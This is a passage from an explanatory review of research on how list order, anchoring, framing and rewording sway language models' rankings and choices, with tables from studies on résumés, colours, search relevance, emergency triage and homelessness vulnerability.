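| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

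The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, so every row starts well above 50% and ends well below it. Only Llama's 60% for third-tier colours could plausibly be chance. The tier where the preference flips differs between models, and for Llama it also differs between the two tasks, so a user could not predict which position would favour a middling option.

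These effects are large. When Yin and colleagues paired male with female candidates, the models somewhat favoured the women, but GPT-4o-mini still chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates had the same gender. At temperature 0, each model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier.

Testing pairs of near-equal options inflates these numbers, because order affects a model's choice most when it barely prefers either option. The model may still have a real but fragile preference in such a pair, one that a change of order can reverse. A 100 to 0 split by position is unlikely between an outstanding résumé and a weak one.

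In triples, preferences also shifted from early to late positions as quality fell, but GPT-4o-mini often preferred the middle option. It chose the middle résumé 86, 92 and 82% of the time in the three lower tiers, and the middle colour 83% of the time in the third tier. Claude 3 Haiku did this less often. It chose the middle colour 69% of the time in the worst tier, and its 47% for the middle résumé in the second tier was not statistically significant. Llama rarely chose the middle colour in the second tier, picking it 10% of the time, compared with 40% for the first and 49% for the last.

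The "lost in the middle" account would predict the opposite of this middle preference, but it is based on prompts far longer than three items, so the two may not conflict. Because a model can favour the middle item, a tester who tries only pairs, or compares only the first and last places, can miss the position that the model favours most. The researchers also tested four colours at a time, with one set per model, and again found strong position preferences in all three models.

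To explain why quality matters, Yin and colleagues suggest that a model has an implicit reference point from its training data and judges each option against it. Options above the reference point get a boost, which leads to primacy, and options below it get a penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because boosting two good options equally would favour neither. It needs a further assumption, such as that the comparison has the most effect on the option the model reads first. Yin and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to extend the idea to the middle preference.

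### Grave and trivial events

None of these experiments asked models to rank events, so applying the results to importance is inference. The simplest approach is to treat quality as how well an option fits the question. A dam failure fits "which matters most?" well, and a golfer's haircut fits it badly. On this reading, a model would favour the first-listed of two grave events but the later-listed of two trivial ones.

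Another reading predicts the opposite. The worst colours were a bad fit for the question, but they were also unpleasant choices for a child's room, and the weak résumés were unwelcome to an employer. If the models were responding to unpleasantness, they would treat a dam failure and a bank collapse as a poor pair, which would help the one listed later. The résumé and colour data can't separate these readings because fit and pleasantness rise together in both tasks.

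A tester could separate these explanations by comparing how the model chooses between two pieces of good news with how it chooses between two pieces of bad news of similar importance. They could also ask which of two trivial events matters least. Both events are good answers to that question, so if the preference depends on how well the events fit the question, the model should switch from favouring the later event to favouring the first.

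Real lists also mix grave and trivial items, whereas each comparison in the experiment stayed within a tier. List order probably won't change whether a model ranks a dam failure above a haircut. But most mixed lists also contain some close calls, such as the election against the bank collapse, and list order could decide those.

### Copying the order of the list

In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of six topics: Albert Einstein, the Second World War, quantum computing, climate change, blockchain and the James Webb telescope. The study is sometimes relevant here because its prompt asked for a thorough description of each topic that would highlight its importance, background and qualities. Each model received all 720 possible orders of the list three times.

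Most of the models described the topics in the order they received them, with a tau close to 1 between input and output. Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral and the two Gemma 2 models were the exceptions. The smaller Gemma often reversed the order or grouped related topics, such as the scientific ones.

The prompt did not ask for a ranking, so keeping the input order was sensible. The result shows a default that could carry over to ranking tasks. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to rank films, its output correlated only weakly with the input order, which suggests that an explicit request for a ranking largely overrides the default, at least in a model of that size.

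Position also affected how much models wrote about each topic. Descriptions tended to be longest for the first and last topics, and when models left a topic out, it was mostly the last one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's descriptions became harder to read further down the list. The core content mostly stayed the same, and Schilcher and colleagues found that the changes were largely in phrasing.

These findings make it harder to infer importance from a model's behaviour, though they don't measure how important the models would rate the topics. Trienes and colleagues made such an inference when they treated the content that survives in a short summary as the content that matters. If a model drops blockchain when it is at the end of the list but keeps it when it is at the start, the omission is partly due to position. Treating a long description as a sign of importance would be the same mistake.

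### Anchoring across the list

Anchoring on the first item can raise or lower the ratings of later items. When the first event is serious, a contrast effect makes the others look minor and lowers their ratings, whereas assimilation pulls their ratings up towards that of the first. Few experiments have tested this properly, and the closest one is about search relevance.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had models score batches of passages from 0 to 3 for their relevance to a search query. The opening passages in a batch were either all highly relevant (scored 3 by human assessors) or all irrelevant (0), while the later passages, all scored 2 by the assessors, stayed the same. The researchers used ten queries with 20 trials each and ran the models at temperature 0.

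For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave the later passages an average score of 0.88 when they followed four highly relevant passages and 1.74 when they followed four irrelevant ones. The next table shows this difference averaged over all ten queries. A positive number indicates contrast, meaning that relevant opening passages lowered the later scores.

| Model | 4 opening, 4 later passages | 4 opening, 8 later | 8 opening, 8 later |
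|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Contrast is clearly the dominant effect. Passages that should be irrelevant to the judgement shifted it by 0.77, which is a lot on a four-value scale. Both GPT models showed contrast in all three set-ups, and GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, showed it more strongly than GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues highlight the reversal in Llama 2 70B, which they compare to assimilation in human assessors. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because the p-value is 0.049 and, with 12 combinations of model and batch length, one such result could easily be chance.

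Contrast changes the order within a single list only if it affects some items more than others, and Chen and colleagues did not report whether it did. If a dam failure at the top of the list lowered the ratings of the other four events by the same amount, their order would stay the same. A uniform drop would still distort comparisons between lists. If an aid agency scored 100 requests in batches of ten and then sorted all the scores, every request listed after a catastrophe in its batch would be penalised. A fixed cut-off, such as funding everything rated 7 or more, has the same problem.

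Their design also changed four or eight passages at once, so it doesn't show what effect a single opening item can have. It also doesn't show whether the models anchored on the earlier passages, on their own scores for those passages, or on both. A model that scores a batch writes its scores one after another, so both are in its context by the time it reaches the fifth passage.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, separated the influence of earlier scores from that of the other items' texts. They had models grade items in batches of 25, stopped the model just before it scored a target item, and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing the earlier scores changed 7 to 23% of the decisions about the target, depending on the model and task. Replacing the other items' texts changed 9 to 26%, so hiding the earlier scores would not be enough to remove the effect.

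One of their tasks, rating how harmful a social-media comment is on a five-level scale, is fairly close to judging importance. The decision was whether a comment reached the level of insults or harassment aimed at a person. On this task and on grading short school answers, regrouping the same items into new random batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions in five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%. Regrouping changed 6 to 15% of decisions in four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

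Decisions about the first item in a batch were the most stable. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in place and reordered its neighbours, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in first place, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% for items further down. This fits with anchoring, because the model scores the first item before it has written any other score. But they reshuffled whole batches and never varied the gravity of the first item alone. No study yet seems to have tested anchoring directly by putting a grave or trivial event first and having the model rate the importance of the rest.

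A number in the prompt can also act as an anchor, separately from any effect of neighbouring items. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which a model scores an answer from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt notes that the answer is a revision. In the other, it also includes an earlier judge's score, which is always below the pass mark of 4. Any difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the displayed score. The same effect could skew the new ratings when someone asks a model to re-rate last week's aid requests with last week's ratings still attached.

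### Anchoring within one item

A model can also anchor on the first thing it reads or writes about a single event. The psychologist Solomon Asch tested people for this by reordering the adjectives that described a person. A tester can do the same with a model by reordering the sentences that describe a bank collapse.

A model can also anchor on its own first score. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. The high correlation alone could mean that GPT-4 doesn't distinguish the two qualities well, but its coherence scores also agreed less with the experts' when coherence was moved later in the answer and nothing else changed. A prompt that asks for an event's death toll,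 economic damage and overall importance in one answer could have the same problem.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between an emergency triage nurse and a patient and asked them to rate the urgency of each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models rated each case after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again after 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the remaining turns, which add vital signs and medical history. A language model wrote 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

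The table shows agreement with the correct urgency level on the 425 conversations, measured using Cohen's kappa weighted to penalise large errors more than small ones. The last three columns show how the final score changed when the researchers altered the conversation.

| Model | Full hospital record | Complaint only | Whole conversation | Complaint deleted | Complaint moved to end | Turns shuffled |
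|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | −0.019 | −0.018 | −0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.010 | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | −0.089 | −0.034 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | −0.040 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | −0.062 | −0.026 | +0.018 |

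No model improved significantly when given the rest of the conversation, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. The later turns did contain useful information. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a rating. They tended to wait longer than the models, and their agreement with the correct level was between 0.887 and 0.943. The best model under the same rules reached 0.295.

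Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint, although their own tests count against the name's implication that the complaint dominates because it comes first. Moving the complaint to the end of the conversation, or shuffling all the turns, did not significantly change any model's final score. Shuffling did lower scores at the early checkpoints, but it also changed which turns the model had seen by then. Only the final checkpoint compares the same content in different orders.

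So if the complaint has a special influence, that influence comes from its content, not its position. Even the influence of the content is uncertain for half of the models, because deleting the complaint significantly hurt only the smaller Gemma and the two Qwens. The other three may have reconstructed it from later turns, since models asked to guess the complaint from the rest of the conversation came reasonably close.

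The models also responded to the later evidence. In the four open models, the added facts typically lowered the probability of the correct level by between a half and five-sixths over the conversation. That looks more like a failure to combine evidence, the other half of the researchers' diagnosis, than anchoring on a first impression. Even where kappa stayed the same, individual patients' ratings could have changed.

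The triage experiment put only one patient in each prompt, so it did not test whether a cardiac arrest at the top of a list lowers the urgency rating of a broken hip below it. A hospital that asked a model to rank the patients in a waiting room would also need to know this.

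## Whether order effects break ties or override a judgement

Suppose a model ranks the election above the bank collapse when the user lists the election first, and the bank collapse above the election when the user swaps them. A sceptic could conclude that the model has no importance ranking at all:

1. A judgement about which event matters more should not depend on the order in which the user lists the events.
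2. The model's output does depend on that order.
3. Therefore the model's output expresses no judgement of importance.

The first premise is nearly right. Order can carry information, because people often list the most important thing first, so a model could reasonably treat order as a hint about the user's view. But that hint would favour the first-listed event, so it can't explain why the models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the second of two poor options.

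The second premise holds for only some pairs. Most pairs kept their order when Bito and colleagues shuffled lists of films and books, but the share that flips varies widely between experiments. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses 27 runs in which a model chose between a model-written text and a human-written one. Across the runs, order decided the winner in 8 to 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%.

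The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A ranking can depend partly on importance and partly on order, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high in direct sunlight still measures temperature. The sceptic would need the much stronger premise that a choice can't be a judgement if order can influence it. That premise would rule out human judgements too, since order also influences people's choices.

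If a model's choice between two events changes when the user swaps their order, a single answer is poor evidence of which event the model ranks higher. This does the user no harm if the model rates the events equally, because order only breaks a tie. But if the model favours one event, order can override that preference, and the model then gives the user the event it ranks lower.

### Near-ties

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, argued early on that order matters mainly when a model is undecided. They reordered the options for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, using the answer key to find the most and least favourable orders. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order and between 84.2% and 97.3% after reordering. In abstract algebra, it scored 57% with the original order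 and between 27% and 80% after reordering.

They think the model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and position decides between them. The swings were larger on tests where the models made more errors. Order also changed InstructGPT's answer on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's. Many of these questions had two nearly synonymous options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" in a question about shop prices.

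Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the unstable questions. That figure means little without the rate for stable questions, because a model might answer yes to nearly every question.

Better evidence comes from work that measures how close the two options are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a model's choices to estimate how much it values each option, and finds that position matters mostly when the model values the two options about equally. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern when models judge which of two answers is better.

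This supports the near-tie reply as a description of where order matters. It doesn't show that order is harmless, because the model still has a preference in a near-tie. A pair flips whenever a position's advantage outweighs that preference, so a strong position bias can flip pairs that aren't especially close. In the most extreme run in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, 84% of the pairs would have to count as near-ties for the reply to hold.

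The same study shows how position can hide a preference. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions against others, position decided 72% of the pairs. Its own descriptions won 63% of all trials, but 83% of the pairs in which it made the same choice in both orders. The other pairs may have been closer, so 83% can't be taken as its preference for the whole set. But anyone who saw only the 63% would probably underestimate how strongly it favoured its own descriptions in the pairs that position didn't decide.

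Developers sometimes treat a pair as a tie when the model's choice flips with the order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a system in which a model compares candidate solutions to a problem. The system asks about each pair in both orders, keeps the result if the answers agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random. A random pick does no harm if the solutions are equally good, but it discards information if the model has a slight preference that the order effect has hidden. The model can also answer "no preference", so a pair can flip even though the model could have declared a tie.

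### Robust, fragile and absent preferences

Yin and colleagues propose a way to tell whether option order broke a tie or overrode a preference. They show the model options a and b in both orders equally often and record P(a), the share of all answers that pick a. They then classify the effect by comparing P(a) at temperature 0 with P(a) at temperature 1.

| Type | P(a) at temperature 0 | P(a) at temperature 1 |
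|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for a | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Indifference | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model with a robust preference for option a picks it in either order. At temperature 0, a fragile preference and indifference look identical because in both cases the model picks whichever option is in the favoured position, so it chooses each option in one of the two orders. Only the extra randomness at temperature 1 can distinguish them.

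Yin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. Across the two orders, each option gets half of the answers, so the results don't show b's small advantage.

Now let temperature 1 add random noise ε to the first-listed option, with every value between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely:

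- When b comes first, it wins if 5.3 + ε > 5, which means ε > −0.3. The probability is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.
- When b comes second, it wins if 5.2 + ε < 5.1, which means ε < −0.1. The probability is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

Averaged over both orders, b wins (0.875 + 0.375)/2 = 62.5% of the time, so repeated sampling reveals a preference for b that is not visible at temperature 0. A tester needs roughly 120 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 62.5% from 50% at the 5% significance level.

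The same reasoning applies to the way language models turn scores into probabilities, although they don't add uniform noise. If a model's raw scores favour b by g and the first-listed option by h, the log-odds of choosing b at temperature 1 are g + h when b comes first and g − h when it comes second. The average is g, so a tester who can see the token probabilities can estimate the preference from two prompts instead of hundreds of samples. Like the worked example, this assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders.

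Yin and colleagues applied the sampling test to their 12 pairs of colours, one for each model and quality tier, with 600 answers per pair. Order had decided the choice in all 12 pairs at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the models showed a significant preference for one colour in eight of them, with p-values below one in a million for three. Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku chose pale linen over oyster 64% of the time. The same test on résumés showed a significant preference in five of 12 pairs, the widest split being 66 to 34.

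These results show that order can override a preference as well as break ties. In pairs where a model has a clear preference, at temperature 0 it picks its less preferred option in one of the two orders. The results also count against the sceptical view that models have no preferences, because there must be a preference for order to override.

But eight out of 12 doesn't measure how common fragile preferences are, because these pairs were closely matched by design and an ordinary list of news events would contain many easier comparisons. Five of the eight preferences were also slight, between 54 and 56%. The weakest has a p-value of 0.039, which appears to come from a one-sided test, judging by the effect size printed beside it. Either colour could win, so a two-sided test is more suitable, and it would leave seven significant pairs.

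The four remaining pairs may still reflect a preference, which is hard to detect when position decides almost every answer, even at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini picked the first-listed of its two best colours 98% of the time, so neither colour could win more than 52% of the answers across both orders. A test with 600 answers can only detect a departure from 50% of about four percentage points or more. A tester would need a higher temperature, or the token probabilities, to tell whether GPT-4o-mini prefers one of the colours.

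The test shows that order made Llama choose an "inferior" colour only in the sense that Llama itself picks that colour less often. There is no outside standard by which hot pink suits a child's room better than burgundy. If the same test found a fragile preference for the election over the bank collapse, it would reveal a ranking that order had hidden, but that ranking could still be a bad one.

The model might also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open models choose between every pair of items in four datasets, including jokes, city populations and the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which the model has to pick the person to sacrifice. Several underlying orderings predicted the choices better than one did. A model that ranks news events could weigh deaths in one comparison and political consequences in another, and its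 answers could then contradict one another even if the order of the items had no effect.

### Consistency within a run and stability across runs

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies such contradictions in two tasks close to judging importance: deciding which homeless household is more vulnerable, and which emergency patient a hospital should see first. It distinguishes consistency within a run, where the pairwise answers don't contradict each other, from consistency between runs, where two runs produce the same final ranking.

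To measure the fit within a run, they count circular triads, which are sets of three items whose pairwise answers run in a circle. With n items, where item i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = C(n, 3) − Σ_i C(s_i, 2),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. The coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940, compares T with the largest possible number:

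ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. A coefficient of 1 means the answers contain no contradictions, and 0 means they contain as many as possible.

For example, suppose the dam failure beats the election, the election beats the bank collapse, and the bank collapse beats the dam failure. All three beat the vaccine approval and the extinction, and the vaccine approval beats the extinction. The events have 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 wins, so T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 3) = 1. With five events T_max is 5, so ζ is 0.8.

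That coefficient is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who flipped a coin for every pair would average 0.5 on five events. Coin-flipping makes a quarter of triads circular on average, whatever the length of the list, but the maximum possible number, T_max, is a larger share of all triads in short lists. On lists of several hundred items, coin-flipping gives a coefficient close to 0, so the measure is much easier to interpret.

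To measure stability across runs, Pokharel and colleagues compute Kendall's tau between the final rankings from two runs. Tau and ζ can disagree completely. A program that shuffles the items at random and then answers every pair according to that shuffle has a ζ of 1, yet its rankings from different runs are unrelated. Another program's final ranking could stay the same in every run even if its answers were circular, as long as it gave the same answers each time.

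The homelessness data come from vulnerability questionnaires that services in St. Louis collected between 2021 and 2024. They cover 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. For emergency care, the researchers sampled 500 patients from a Boston hospital's records, matching the mix of urgency levels that triage nurses had assigned. The models saw each patient's vital signs, main complaint, medications and basic demographics.

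Three small models made the comparisons at temperature 0.1: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama 8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each run covered a random 40% of the pairs, with the two cases in each pair shown in random order. The researchers combined the answers using Rank Centrality, which simulates a random walk from losers towards winners and ranks each case by how often the walk visits it.

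| Cases | Llama ζ | DeepSeek ζ | Qwen ζ | Llama tau | DeepSeek tau | Qwen tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.929 | 0.839 | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.853 | 0.903 |
| Families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

On all four datasets, Llama was the most consistent within runs and Qwen was the most stable across runs. But Qwen's answers contradicted one another most on three of the datasets, so Pokharel and colleagues conclude that choosing a model on one measure alone can mislead.

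The evidence is much stronger for Llama's lead than for Qwen's. Llama's ζ beat the runner-up's by 0.05 to 0.07, and no model's ζ differed by more than 0.01 between its two runs. Qwen's lead in tau was 0.046 for families, but only 0.005 for single adults and about 0.001 for the other two groups. Each tau comes from a single pair of runs, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

These coefficients imply that about 2 to 5% of triads were circular, compared with 25% if the models had chosen at random. A model that chose purely by position would also have produced about 25%, because the researchers randomised the order within each comparison. The results are therefore good evidence against the sceptic's claim that such models have no ranking, at least for these tasks.

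A tau of 0.9 on the families data doesn't mean that these models would do equally well in a shuffle test, where one prompt has to produce the entire ranking. Each family was compared with about 280 others in a run, so errors in individual comparisons largely averaged out. In the researchers' simulations, judges with the same ζ of 0.5 reached a tau of roughly 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100.

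Some of the contradictions may also come from how the researchers interpreted the answers. The models occasionally named one case in the decision line but argued for the other in the explanation. The researchers used Qwen to extract the final decision from each answer, which could have introduced errors.

Pokharel and colleagues also argue that the contradictions don't follow the pattern near-ties would produce. In a standard statistical model where neighbouring items are hardest to tell apart, the share of circular triads shrinks as the list grows. The share stayed roughly constant in their data.

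This argument doesn't work, because they varied the list's length by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random subset contains a random sample of the triads, so the average circular share has to stay the same wherever the contradictions lie. They also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that circular preferences are more common among items of similar quality, as the near-tie account predicts.

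The researchers recommend a small check before committing to a full ranking. The user picks about 30 cases, has the model compare all 435 pairs, and computes ζ. If ζ is low, more comparisons won't remove the contradictions. If it is high but the final ranking changes between runs, the user should collect more comparisons. In the families data, Qwen had the lowest ζ in the whole table but also the highest tau, so a final ranking can be stable even when ζ is low. However, a low ζ means that there are more contradictions behind the ranking, and a household's place may depend on how the software happens to resolve them.

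### Consistent but biased

A model can score perfectly on both measures and still be biased. Suppose the prompt always lists the household with the lower case number first, and the model always picks the first household. Household 1 then beats all the others, household 2 beats all but household 1, and so on, which ranks the households by case number. There are no circular triads, so ζ is 1. A second run gives the same ranking, so tau is also 1.

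Randomising the order within each comparison prevents this, because position bias then produces contradictions that lower ζ. It doesn't help with a bias caused by something in the item itself, such as a candidate's name. Claude 3 Haiku preferred some names to others when Yin and colleagues attached them to the same résumés. It chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although each name appeared equally often with each résumé and in each position. In comparisons of three candidates, where names averaged 32 wins, Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Nicole Harris won 8.

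A strong enough preference of this kind would survive every reordering and count as robust under Yin and colleagues' definitions. It could also produce the same ranking in every run, with no circular triads. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. Neither measure uses the nurses' urgency levels or the questionnaire scores, so a high value doesn't show that the model put the right patient first. To find a bias towards a name, a tester has to change only the name in the prompt.

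## Rewording the items or the question

A tester has to reword an item or the question to detect a bias that comes from an item's description. Shuffling the list can't expose this bias, because the description moves with the item.

Most research on rewording has measured choices, advice or ratings. The benchmark *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is an exception because it also has models rank requests for aid.

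### Framing and its lookalikes

Equivalence framing states the same fact in different words. Emphasis framing keeps all the facts but makes some more prominent. A tester can easily mistake adding information about an item or changing the ranking criterion for framing. The table shows all four changes for the dam failure.

| Change | One version | Other version | Should the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
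| Equivalence framing | Of the 100 people below the dam, 90 survived | Of the 100 people below the dam, 10 died | No |
| Emphasis framing | The dam failure killed 10 people and also cut power to a city | The dam failure cut power to a city and also killed 10 people | Usually not |
| Added information | The dam failure killed 10 people | The dam failure killed 10 people after its owner ignored two warnings | Perhaps |
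| Changed criterion | Which event is most important? | Which event most needs emergency aid? | Yes, if the criteria favour different events |

Equivalence is a strict test because each version has to follow from the other. "Ninety people survived" means the same as "ten people died" only if the reader knows that a hundred people were there. Emphasis framing is looser, and the fact a writer stresses can be a hint about what the writer thinks matters. When the writer stresses a fact by putting it first, emphasis framing overlaps with anchoring within one item.

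Like a contrast effect, framing changes a ranking only if it affects some items more than others. This can easily happen in a list compiled from several newspapers, where one report gives the number of survivors and another gives the number of deaths.

### A sure outcome or a gamble

In the best-known framing test, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, people choose between two responses to a disease that threatens 600 people. They tend to prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain over a gamble, but they tend to choose the gamble when the same programme is described as letting 400 die for certain.

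Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether this effect shrinks when a model can read more before it chooses. Their four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. Two scenarios give the risky option a 1-in-3 chance of success, which makes the two options equal on average, and the other two give its chance as a range of 10 to 50%. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

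Seven information cards gave more detail about the two options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. The researchers either withheld the cards or let the model choose up to two, three or four to read before it answered. The models nearly always opened as many as they were allowed. The table shows the gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. Each gap is based on about 120 runs per wording at temperature 1.

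| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model was much less likely to choose the safe option when the prompt described losses. With cards, the gap's whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two). In another six, the gap was below 10 points but its interval extended past 10. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

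The narrower gap between wordings in the other four models does not show that information made them less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards' details count against the gamble, so they give a model a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so the gap had to close when its share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% to 96%. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, they still found a significant effect of wording at every card limit in every model, except for Qwen3 with two cards. Opening cards also added a step to the conversation, which could explain part of the drop between no cards and two.

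Small details of wording mattered too. Nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the disease scenario in which 400 people "will die for certain". Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were 0 to 3 points. Its resemblance to a famous textbook problem, or its explicit mention of deaths, may have influenced the models' answers. GPT-4o-mini's gap differed by 35 to 48 points between the original sentences and two paraphrases at every card limit above zero.

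Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who opened zero to four cards. When they had opened at most one card, students chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The difference was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, neither distinguishable from zero.

These data don't show that reading more made the students less susceptible to framing. The gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios, so the 19-point difference could reflect topic and position as well as wording. The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later, loss-worded scenarios, perhaps because they were tired.

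All of these results concern choices between two responses to one disaster, with both responses worded the same way. They show that a model's preferences can depend heavily on whether the responses are described in terms of gains or losses, but they don't show whether the model would rank the disaster above a bank collapse.

### Reasoning models

All six models in that experiment answered directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) report in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models are highly sensitive to it. They compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and small open models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other conversational models chose it much less reliably.

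This result is weaker evidence about framing than it appears, because the two versions of each pair describe different outcomes rather than the same outcome in different words. In one pair, the gain version offers a choice between an 80% chance of getting 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The loss version offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500.

The measure also treats very different patterns alike. If p_gain and p_loss are the shares of answers that pick the gamble in each version, then

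frame consistency = 1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|.

The formula gives these scores for three ways of choosing in that pair:

| Pattern | p_gain | p_loss | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the sure amount both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Psychologists usually associate the second pattern with gain and loss framing, yet it gets a perfect score. The third pattern is plain caution, and it gets the worst possible score. This scoring may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that framing influenced people considerably less than it influenced conversational models.

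Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, ran a fairer test, because the versions they compared are equivalent. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law, such as whether to adopt a treatment. One version might give an 80% chance of success, and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models, run at temperature 0, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

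The advice changed category in 32.4% of cases. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 63.3%. The rate was 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that had seemed insensitive to framing, and 33.4% for GPT-5, both slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini's 29.2%. Training for reasoning therefore doesn't seem to remove sensitivity to equivalence framing. It may help with gambles that a model can settle by arithmetic, but a model can't calculate in the same way which of two news events matters more.

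Most of the changes were mild, as 98% involved "uncertain" and only 0.63% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". At least 92% of them went in the expected direction, with loss wording turning "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". Some of the 32.4% must be sampling noise, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated prompts on three of the models, answers differed substantially more between wordings than within one wording.

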